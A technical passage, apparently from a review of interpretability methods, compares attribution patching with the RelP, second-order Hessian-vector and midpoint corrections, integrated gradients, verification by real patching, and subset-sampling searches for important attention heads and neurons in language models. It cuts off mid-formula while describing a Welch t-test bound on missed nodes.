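$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \rho(n).$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining the outputs of neural networks. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards. Each type of layer has its own rule, and the rules are meant to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, a paper that Nanda co-wrote, used the following rules:

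- **Normalisation:** the denominator is a constant, as in GIM.
- **GELU and SiLU:** the coefficient is the neuron's output divided by its input.
- **Linear layers:** the ordinary gradient applies. LRP has other rules for these layers, which reduce noise or emphasise positive contributions, but the experiments did not use them.
- **Multiplicative gates:** the gradient is halved. This matters only for the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because the others have no such gates.
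- **Attention:** the ordinary gradient applies. LRP has a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but the experiments left it out.

An implementation of RelP that includes LRP's attention rule cannot rank queries and keys. They affect the output only through the attention weights, so the rule would give them all an estimate of zero. Without the rule, RelP does not correct for a saturated softmax, but it should work with a fused attention kernel. The other rules need only a few stop-gradients in the code.

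RelP differs from GIM mainly in its rule for activation functions. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the coefficient is $\Phi(x)$. This is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, and it is exact if the input changes to zero. It is also never negative, whereas the true slope of GELU is negative for inputs below about −0.75. If a neuron's input rises from −1 to 2, its output rises by 2.11. The estimated change is −0.25 with the ordinary gradient and 0.48 with the RelP rule, which gets the sign right but is still much too small. For a neuron that starts at −3, the rule predicts almost no change whatever the new input is.

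LRP conserves total relevance when the coefficient multiplies the clean activation. RelP instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between two activations, so conservation does not guarantee good estimates of patching effects. The support for RelP is therefore experimental.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and AtP with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to choose between two names. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and calculated the correlation (Pearson's r) between estimated and measured effects:

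| Model | MLP outputs, AtP → RelP | Attention outputs, AtP → RelP | Residual stream, AtP → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
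| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The improvement for MLP outputs is large in most of the models, and in GPT-2 Large the correlation rises from nearly zero to 0.956. The first MLP layer probably explains part of this, since Nanda had already found bad estimates for it in GPT-2 Small. Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers, so a few very wrong estimates in one layer can greatly lower the correlation across all layers. RelP's estimates for the first MLP layer were visibly better in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large.

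RelP improved little on plain AtP for attention outputs. In six of the eight models, the correlation changed by between −0.017 (GPT-2 Small) and +0.032. This fits with the decision to leave out the attention rule, but plain AtP was already accurate for most of these models, so there was little to gain. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, improved throughout, but its correlations remained poor. Even at its best correlation, 0.622, the estimates account for less than 40% of the variance in the measured effects. With only one model of that size, it is hard to tell whether the cause is scale or something particular to Qwen2-7B.

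Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report how much each rule contributes. Baroni and colleagues found that removing the nonlinearity of normalisation from GPT-2 Small did not improve attribution patching on the residual stream, so RelP's gain there may come mostly from the rule for activation functions. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different measures of accuracy.

The correlations also don't cover individual queries, keys or neurons, the nodes where Kramár and colleagues found the worst false negatives. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not compare RelP with AtP\*, and Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

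A second experiment used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable parts. RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients, a method that needs several times as many passes. When the nodes were ordinary neurons, RelP's circuits did somewhat better.

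## Second-order corrections

GIM and RelP change the derivative at certain operations by a fixed rule, whatever the size of the patch. A second-order correction keeps the true derivatives and also accounts for how quickly the gradient changes as the node moves towards its noise value. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang propose one-step and multi-step versions of such a correction.

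### Half the second derivative

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of a Taylor expansion. The next term is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the node. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{HVP}}(n) = \delta^{\top}\nabla f(a) + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

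The code never has to build $H$. It needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, which it gets by differentiating twice:

1. Run the backward pass from the metric, and keep a record of that computation so that the code can differentiate it in turn.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the activation. The result is $H\delta$.
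4. Take the dot product with $\delta$ and halve it.

In PyTorch, step 1 requires the option `create_graph=True`. Fused attention kernels generally don't support step 3, so the model usually has to run with ordinary attention.

The remaining error is of third order. If the second derivative changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the error is at most $L_3|\delta|^3/6$. This can still be large when the patch is long, so the second version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each:

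$$\hat I_{K}(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla f(a_{k-1}) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

Each step covers a distance of $|\delta|/K$, so its error is at most $L_3|\delta|^3/(6K^3)$. The $K$ errors add up to at most $L_3|\delta|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps divides the bound by four. Every step after the first needs a new forward pass because the node has a different value at each step.

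### A saturated weight needs several steps

In the sigmoid example, the patch lowers the logit of an attention weight from 6 to −2. The second-order estimates of the change in the weight are:

| Estimate | Predicted change in weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.02 |
| One HVP step | −0.10 |
| Two steps | −1.09 |
| Four steps | −0.95 |
| Eight steps | −0.89 |
| True change | −0.88 |

One step barely helps because the flat part of the sigmoid has almost no curvature either. At a logit of 6, the slope and the second derivative both have magnitudes of about 0.0025. With two steps, the second starts at a logit of 2, on the steep part of the curve. The parabola that fits the curve there keeps falling after the sigmoid has levelled off, so the predicted drop is more than 1, which is impossible for an attention weight.

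The error bound is too loose to be useful here. The second derivative of the sigmoid changes by at most 1/8 per unit, which gives a bound of 10.7 for one step and 0.67 for four steps.

The estimate gets worse as saturation deepens. If the logit falls from 20 to −2, even two steps predict a change of only −0.009. The QK fix gets the change in the weight right in both cases with one sigmoid evaluation. For queries and keys, the second-order correction is therefore a poor substitute for recomputing the softmax.

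The second-order term looks more promising for cancellation. The node in the GradDrop example has a true total of 0.10 but an AtP estimate of 0.001. If most of that error comes from curvature in the later layers, the second-order term would recover most of the true total, including its sign, which GradDrop's score lacks. But Zhang and Wang did not test nodes with cancellation separately, so this is only a reason to try the correction.

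### Fourteen combinations of model and task

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention head outputs in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The noise prompt swaps the names in the name task and has a random token in one position in the other two tasks. The table gives the percent error on the five heads with the largest true effects, the same measure as in their test of GIM. The last column gives integrated gradients (IG) for comparison.

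| Model and task | Plain AtP | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a later year | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
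| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a name | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a later year | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

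One step lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 4% and 92%. The median reduction over all 14 was about 26%. In their text, Zhang and Wang report a 72–90% reduction in this measure for attention heads, but only one row of their table shows a reduction that large. Those percentages match a different measure in their appendix, the median error over all heads, which fell from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example. Most heads have small effects, so this median mainly describes unimportant heads, and the table is a better guide for finding the important ones.

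On the name task in Pythia-410M, using one step raised the error from 22% without correction to 47%. The patches were so large that the parabola overshot, much as the second step does in the sigmoid example. Using five steps gave an error of 18%, only slightly below the uncorrected error.

As the number of steps grows, both multi-step HVP and integrated gradients should converge to the effect that activation patching measures. On the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both, the methods agree to within about 0.5 percentage points, yet both are still 32% to 64% off. On the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients even had a slightly larger error with 35 points than with ten. Since the two methods agree so closely, they have probably converged, and perhaps they estimate a different quantity from the one Zhang and Wang measured. Zhang and Wang do not explain the gap, and until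 someone does, we can learn little about second-order correction from the remaining errors on these tasks.

The correction recovered some false negatives. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the fifth layer that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the name task, 0.765, but plain AtP estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This is an improvement, but patching the top 27 heads in the plain AtP ranking would also have found this head and measured its exact effect, using 27 forward passes per prompt. Over all 144 heads, one step made almost no difference to Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, which went from 0.568 to 0.567.

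Zhang and Wang also tested circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, calculating a separate correction for each edge. Five-step HVP raised CPR on GPT-2's name task from 1.19 to 2.24, close to the 2.30 achieved by real patching of each edge. On the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reached 1.76, well above the 1.21 for real patching. As with GIM, more accurate estimates of single-edge effects can't fully explain a score higher than real patching's.

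### Integrated gradients and the midpoint

The effect of a patch is the integral of the gradient along the straight line from the clean activation to the noise activation. Integrated gradients approximates this integral without second derivatives, by averaging the gradient at $S$ points on the line. In the version Zhang and Wang compare with, only one head's activation changes while everything upstream stays at its clean value.

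Zhang and Wang count one backward pass per point for integrated gradients and two per step for HVP, so ten points take as many passes as five steps. With ten passes each, seven of nine comparisons were statistical ties, and HVP won the other two by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. They also say integrated gradients needs 3.5 times as much compute as HVP on the difficult Pythia-410M task, because five HVP steps (18.03%) beat 35-point integrated gradients (18.47%). But ten-point integrated gradients reached 17.26% with the same number of passes as five HVP steps, so this comparison does not show that HVP saves compute.

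*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original implementation of integrated gradients for edges evaluates the gradient at the end of each interval. Using the midpoint instead makes the error shrink with $1/S^2$ rather than $1/S$, without extra computation. In the sigmoid example, the true change is −0.878. Ten endpoints give −0.915, ten midpoints give −0.881, and five HVP steps, which also need ten backward passes, give −0.920.

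A single midpoint gradient is already a second-order method. Expanding the metric around the middle of the patch gives

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \delta^{\top}\nabla f\!\left(a+\tfrac12\delta\right) + \text{terms of third order and higher}.$$

Taking the gradient at the midpoint between the two activations cancels the second-order terms, because the endpoints are equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. For a scalar activation that changes by $\delta$, the leading error is $f'''\delta^3/24$. One Hessian-vector product (HVP) step has a leading error of $f'''\delta^3/6$, which is four times as large, and needs two backward passes instead of one. Using $2K$ midpoints takes as many backward passes as $K$ HVP steps and gives a leading error 16 times smaller.

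*Whose Effect Is It?*, published in November 2026, proves that the second-order term vanishes and tests the midpoint gradient on whole residual-stream vectors, which plain AtP estimates badly. In each of six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, the median ratio of the midpoint estimate to the measured effect was between 1.01 and 1.03. The midpoint estimate was closer to the measured effect than the plain AtP estimate at 79–86% of the layers and positions tested. These effects were averaged over many prompt pairs, so estimates for single pairs may be worse. The second-order error returns if a gradient taken at the midpoint of the whole vector is used to estimate the effect of patching only one direction within it.

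Taking the gradient at the midpoint does not reliably correct for saturation. In the sigmoid example, the midpoint is at a logit of 2, and the gradient there happens to give a good prediction, −0.84. If the logit goes from 6 to −6 instead, the midpoint is at the steepest part of the curve, and the prediction is −3.0 for a true change of −0.995. If it goes from 20 to −2, the midpoint is still in the flat region, and the prediction is −0.003.

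### Are local fixes structurally incomplete?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the network responds downstream of the patched component, and that earlier fixes are "structurally incomplete" because they account only for the nonlinearity next to the component. Their evidence concerns neurons patched before the activation function $\phi$. When they predicted the error from the curvature of $\phi$ alone, as $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\delta^2$, the estimates were off by more than 750%. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

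This does not test AtP\*. The QK fix of Kramár and colleagues captures the softmax's full response to the patch, not just the second-order term, and multiplies it by the gradient of the metric. The formula that failed has no such factor. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the metric with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{d^2\mathcal L}{dz^2} = \frac{d\mathcal L}{d\phi}\,\phi''(z) + \frac{d^2\mathcal L}{d\phi^2}\,\phi'(z)^2.$$

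The first term is the local contribution, and it includes $d\mathcal L/d\phi$, which varies across neurons. Leaving out this derivative would produce a large error and a weak correlation even if the activation function were the network's only nonlinearity.

Zhang and Wang leave AtP\* out of their main results table, and in the appendix they compare it only on nodes that the QK fix does not change. They are right that the error for head outputs comes from further downstream, but they did not test queries and keys.

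Their own measurements on neurons suggest that local fixes can work very well. Since real patching gives the same result on either side of the activation function, any difference between the two estimates must come from how they treat it. In Pythia-2.8B, with 27,393 measurements at each location, the median errors were:

| Where the neuron is patched | Plain AtP | One HVP step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the activation function | 35.4% | 15.6% |
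| After the activation function | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Moving the patch past the activation function removed most of the error and required no extra passes. It did better than the second-order correction, which had almost nothing left to improve once the patch was moved. In Pythia-410M, the error similarly fell from 35.2% to 4.3%. The local nonlinearity was the main source of error for these neurons.

### The reliability score needs the product it is supposed to save

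Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\delta^{\top}\nabla f(a)|}.$$

If the third-order remainder is small, $\tilde R$ is close to the relative error of the AtP estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

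The score can be a useful warning even when the correction fails. In the sigmoid example, the score is about 4, although the true error is over 40 times the estimate. Near saturation at 1, the sigmoid's first and second derivatives are almost equal in size, so the score is about half the change in the logit, no matter how saturated the sigmoid is.

In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Because the score is relative, it can also be high for a node whose estimate and true effect are both negligible, and such nodes don't matter for a ranking. The many false alarms would do little harm if checking them took little compute.

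The bigger problem is that scoring every component and correcting only the flagged ones saves no compute over correcting them all. Calculating the score requires $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and the correction is half of that number, so correcting a scored component takes only one addition.

The speedup that Zhang and Wang report depends on leaving out the time needed to compute the score, which determines which edges to correct. For 32,491 edges in GPT-2, they measured 1.6 seconds for plain attribution patching and 5.8 seconds for HVP on all edges. They estimate about 1.9 seconds for the selective method, which flags 7% of the edges. That estimate is the 1.6 seconds plus 7% of the difference, and including the score would bring it back to about 5.8 seconds. Their claim that selective correction achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute has the same problem if it counts only the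 corrections.

The score could save compute if used to choose which components get several steps. Correcting a component with five steps takes ten backward passes. Scoring it takes two, which the code can reuse as the first of the five steps. If 40% of components are flagged for the remaining four steps, the average is $2 + 0.4\times 8 = 5.2$ backward passes per component.

### One exact patch costs less than one HVP

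Activation patching finds a node's true effect with one forward pass. An HVP for that node takes more compute, even if all nodes share the clean forward pass and the first backward pass, because the second differentiation goes back through both. Five HVP steps take five forward and ten backward passes, or about 25 forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. The scale Zhang and Wang use to compare corrections does not reflect this difference, because it counts only backward passes and activation patching needs none.

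There is therefore no reason to use an HVP, a midpoint gradient or integrated gradients for a single node when the experimenter can run the patch. Zhang and Wang had to patch all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on every prompt to calculate the errors in their table. By this count, that takes less compute than correcting each head separately.

The same two researchers and a third co-author later confirmed this in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting 256 neurons of Gemma-2-9B with four HVP steps took longer than actually patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Integrated gradients with four points was at least as accurate as four-step HVP and took about half the time, but it was still slower than actual patching.

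A Hessian-vector product (HVP) can only be competitive if many nodes share it. The appendix of *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes a shortcut that computes one product for all components at once, then reads off each component's part. This would explain why Zhang and Wang could run five-step HVP at 8 billion parameters but call integrated gradients, which needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, infeasible at that size. Five-step HVP would need just as many passes if each head had its own product. They don't make clear which results use the shortcut.

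The shortcut changes what the correction measures. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in node $i$, and $H_{ij}$ the block of second derivatives for nodes $i$ and $j$. The part of the shared product that belongs to node $i$ gives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

Only the first term belongs in the estimate for patching node $i$ alone. The sum describes interactions with other nodes that change at the same time. In the earlier example of 3 multiplied by 4, plain AtP is exact for either number alone, but the shared HVP adds 6 and turns the correct −12 into −6.

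These interactions are large in real models. On the name task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the combined size of a head's interactions to the head's own curvature. The median was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152. Unless the interactions cancel, their sum will be much larger than the curvature term that the correction needs.

Random signs can remove the interactions on average. If the code multiplies each node's change by a random +1 or −1 before calculating the product, then multiplies node $i$'s result by node $i$'s sign, the expected value is the node's own curvature. The interactions become noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. At a ratio of 77, it takes about 6,000 products to make the noise as small as the curvature, which is far more than the number of passes needed to patch all 1,152 heads.

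The random-sign method can still be useful if a long analysis reuses its results. Zhang and colleagues calculated 400 shared products on 50 prompts, used them to learn which heads tend to have large errors, and then patched those heads on new prompts. They compared this with using the same total compute to patch the heads with the largest AtP estimates. For factual tasks, with 128 patches per prompt and compute projected over 10,000 prompts, the learned choice had 31% lower error in Qwen3-8B and 35% lower error in Qwen2.5-7B. With 16 patches per prompt, it had higher error in both models. With compute projected over 1,000 prompts, the learned choice gave no significant improvement on any task, and patching the heads with the largest estimates was usually better.

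## Verifying top-ranked candidates with real patching

All these estimates contain errors, but a single forward pass measures a node's true effect on a prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter that decides which nodes to patch for real. They call the patching stage verification. The whole procedure is:

1. Estimate the effect of every node, with whatever corrections suit the nodes and prompts.
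2. Sort the nodes by the absolute value of their estimates.
3. Patch them one at a time from the top down, and measure the change in the metric.
4. Replace each estimate with the measured effect.
5. Stop, and rank the patched nodes again by their measured effects.

With several prompt pairs, step 3 patches the node on every pair and averages the signed effects, so each node takes one forward pass per pair. A few pairs may be enough for a first look. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on more efficient attention for long prompts, patched attention heads to decide which to leave unchanged, and found that the ranking was already stable with about six samples.

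A patched run can take less compute than a full forward pass. The patch changes nothing in earlier layers, so the code can load the clean activations at the patched layer and compute only from there.

### Where to stop

The simplest rule is to patch a fixed number of heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) patches the 50 that rank highest in an initial screening. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studies how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. Each time the model writes part of a code, Saha Roy ranks all 1,600 heads by a gradient estimate and measures the top 40 exactly. He also measures the 16 heads that rank highest across the decisions so far, which should catch some heads that are usually important but get a low estimate on one decision.

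How many candidates to patch depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues patched neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer, in order of estimated effect size. With compute equivalent to roughly 256 patches per layer, they found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Reducing the total error over all neurons, patched or not, to 1% of the total effect size took 32 patches for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for choosing a name, and 5,664 for facts, which is 40% of the layer. Someone who wants accurate values for every neuron therefore can't reuse a stopping point from another task.

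Another option is to stop verifying when the estimates fall below a threshold. If the experimenter wants every node with an effect of at least 0.1, and believes that the estimates are too small by a factor of five at most, the threshold is 0.02. This method can miss nodes if the assumed factor is too low. In the saturated key example, plain AtP estimated −0.03 for an effect of about −1.32, which is too small by a factor of 44.

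The measured effects also help decide when to stop patching. If the last node with an effect above 0.1 was at rank 180 and the next 800 patches found no others, continuing down the list will probably find few more. This is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes the ranking is still somewhat informative at that depth.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that experimenters may sometimes skip verification if they are not very concerned about false positives or false negatives.

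### What the measured effects leave open

Verification removes false positives but misses any important node that the experimenter doesn't patch. If 5,000 other nodes have estimates larger than 0.03 in magnitude, the experimenter won't find the saturated key until the 5,001st patch, and can't tell from the earlier results that it exists.

Patching every node one at a time still misses components that have no effect until others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads that write the correct name changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight documented backup heads compensated.

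Gong and colleagues look for such heads by measuring each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking put a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a GradDrop version of AtP\* on the intact model. The method takes two runs per candidate and requires the experimenter to already know the main heads, which verification can identify.

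A measured effect also holds only for the chosen direction of patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranks the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by their exact effects in both directions. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For choosing a name, with a noise prompt that used other names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was only 0.15.

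Finally, a real effect may have little to do with the behaviour under study. As a control, Saha Roy applied the same procedure to ordinary prose, at positions where the model makes no coding decision, with a random letter as the target. He still found 309 heads with significantly positive effects and 282 with significantly negative ones, so he subtracts a head's effect at these positions from its effect on coding decisions. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* instead tests whether candidate heads also respond to text that has the right vocabulary but none of the relevant records.

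### The cost of verified recall

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues ask how much compute each one needs to verify the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. Let $E$ be the compute for the estimates, in forward passes, and let $r_k$ be the position in the estimated ranking of the node with the $k$-th largest true effect. On one prompt pair, the cost is

$$C_K = E + \max_{k \leq K} r_k,$$

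because the experimenter has to patch down to the lowest-ranked of the $K$ nodes. A perfect ranking that took no compute would cost $K$.

For example, suppose that the five nodes with the largest true effects in a 36-layer model have positions 2, 1, 4, 300 and 9 in the AtP ranking. GradDrop moves the fourth of them from 300 to 10 and leaves the others where they are. Estimation takes about 4 forward passes for plain AtP and 76 for GradDrop without reuse of intermediate results. The costs are then:

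| Nodes to find ($K$) | Plain AtP | AtP with GradDrop | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 78 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 78 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 3 |
| 4 | 304 | 86 | 4 |
| 5 | 304 | 86 | 5 |

Kramár and colleagues also summarise each method in a single score. They divide the cost for each $K$ by the cost of the perfect ranking and take a geometric mean with weights of $1/K$:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\log (C_K/K)}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right).$$

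A perfect ranking scores 1. With these weights, the range from 10 to 99 nodes counts about as much as the range from 100 to 999. The geometric mean keeps a few very large values from dominating the score.

In this small example, plain AtP scores 7.4 and GradDrop 44, although GradDrop finds all five nodes with less than a third of the compute that plain AtP needs. About two thirds of the weight falls on $K=1$ and $K=2$, where GradDrop's extra backward passes don't help. Kramár and colleagues warn that the score may not reflect a particular experimenter's needs, and advise looking at the full curve of compute required.

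They also report the compute needed to find 90% of the top $K$ nodes, so that one badly ranked node doesn't determine the result. Both versions require patching every node to measure its true effect. They can be used to compare methods on models where that is feasible, but someone who uses attribution patching to avoid a full sweep can't calculate them.

### Searching without gradients

Kramár and colleagues compared AtP with four methods that use only forward passes. AtP did better than all four on their measure, but these methods may still help with whole layers or residual-stream nodes, where gradients are less reliable.

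The baseline is to patch nodes in random order. With $N$ nodes, finding the top $K$ takes $K(N+1)/(K+1)$ forward passes on average. For 10,000 nodes, finding the most important one takes about 5,000 passes, and finding all of the top ten takes about 9,100.

With many prompt pairs, a better version alternates between two steps. The first step patches every unverified node on one pair that hasn't yet been used for that node. The second ranks these nodes by the average size of their effects so far and verifies the top $N/D$ on all pairs, where $D$ is the number of pairs. With 12,000 nodes and 120 pairs, the first step takes 12,000 passes and the second takes up to another 12,000 to verify 100 nodes. This works well for nodes with large effects on many pairs.

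The other three methods patch several nodes at once and assume that their effects approximately add up:

$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n\in\eta} I(n),$$

where $\eta$ is the set of patched nodes.

**Blocks.** This method randomly assigns the nodes to blocks of a fixed size $B$ and patches each block as a unit. It then goes through the blocks, largest effect first, and patches their nodes one by one. If only one node matters, finding it takes at most $N/B + B$ passes. For 10,000 nodes, the best block size is 100, which gives at most 200 passes. Smaller blocks mean more blocks to test, while larger ones mean more irrelevant nodes to patch in each promising block. Kramár and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 250.

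The hierarchical method groups blocks into larger blocks, over several levels. The search starts with the largest blocks and repeatedly splits the most promising one into three. Finding one important node among 10,000 takes about 25 passes. Three is the best whole number in this idealised case because the number of passes is proportional to $B/\log B$, where $B$ is now the number of parts.

**Subset sampling.** Instead of fixing the groups, this method draws a new random set for every run, including each node independently with a small probability $p$. The estimate for a node is the average effect of the runs that patched it minus the average effect of those that didn't:

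$$\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar i_+(n) - \bar i_-(n).$$

In subset sampling, every run contributes to the estimate for every node and can use a different prompt pair, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. Blocks and Hierarchical need more compute as the number of pairs grows. When gradients are unsuitable and a full sweep would take too much compute, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend Blocks for a single pair and subset sampling for many.

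Disabling random subsets of a model's components is an older idea with several recent variants. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) fits a linear regression to the resulting outputs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression that sets most effects to zero, which allows fewer runs than there are heads if only a few heads matter.

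Such a method can find the dominant heads without ranking the rest well. Bair and colleagues looked for heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for maths problems. Testing all 1,024 heads individually takes 1,024 evaluations. With 300, their method found on average 53% of the top five heads from that full test and 27% of the top ten. They say these figures are low because two heads account for most of the loss in accuracy, so the order of the others matters little. Someone who wants a complete list of important nodes would still miss many of them.

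### When effects do not add up

The additivity assumption can fail badly when components back each other up. Gong and colleagues found that disabling the three main name-writing heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Patching a set of nodes can also have a smaller effect than patching only some of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on the name task and lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68. Patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The effect of patching a large block is therefore an unreliable guide to the effects of its nodes, since a block may look unimportant when two of its nodes have large effects of opposite sign.

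Random subsets reduce these problems if $p$ is small. At $p = 0.5$, a run that patches one of the eleven heads that Gong and colleagues removed together almost certainly patches at least one of the other ten. At $p = 0.01$, the probability is under 10%, so most runs that patch the head measure it without the other ten.

Kramár and colleagues derive the resulting bias for a simple model in which nodes interact only in pairs. If $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra effect of patching $n$ and $n'$ together, then

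$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I_{\text{SS}}(n)\big] = I(n) + p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'}.$$

The bias is proportional to the sampling probability. The experiments used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, since larger ones had consistently done worse early on.

One might expect a small $p$ to make the estimates noisier, since each node then appears in fewer runs. But the runs also vary less, because each one patches fewer other nodes. If effects add up exactly on a single prompt pair, the two changes cancel, and with $M$ runs the standard error is approximately

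$$\text{SE}(n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n'\neq n} I(n')^2}.$$

This doesn't depend on $p$. It does depend heavily on the largest effects among the other nodes.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses 200 subsets, each disabling about 5% of 1,152 heads, and calls its additive model a heuristic for ranking. It is sensible to treat any of these estimates as a heuristic, and the experimenter can verify the top-ranked candidates as with AtP.

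### A statistical bound on missed nodes

Subset sampling is more useful in combination with AtP\*, as a check on the nodes that AtP\* ranks low. Kramár and colleagues use it to obtain an upper limit on the largest effect that remains outside the top of the ranking. For the nodes outside the top 1,024, the check works as follows:

1. Set aside the 1,024 nodes with the largest AtP\* estimates.
2. Draw a random subset of the remaining nodes and a random prompt pair. Patch the whole subset and record the effect.
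3. Repeat this many times. For each remaining node, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the effects in the runs with the node, and the same for the runs without it.
4. Choose a threshold $\theta$. For each node, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least $\theta$ in size.
5. Find the lowest $\theta$ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining node.

The null hypothesis in step 4 is that there is a large effect, rather than the usual hypothesis of no effect, because the experimenter wants evidence that there is no large effect.

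Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal variances. If $s_\pm$ are the standard deviations and $m_\pm$ the numbers of runs with and without the node, the test statistic is

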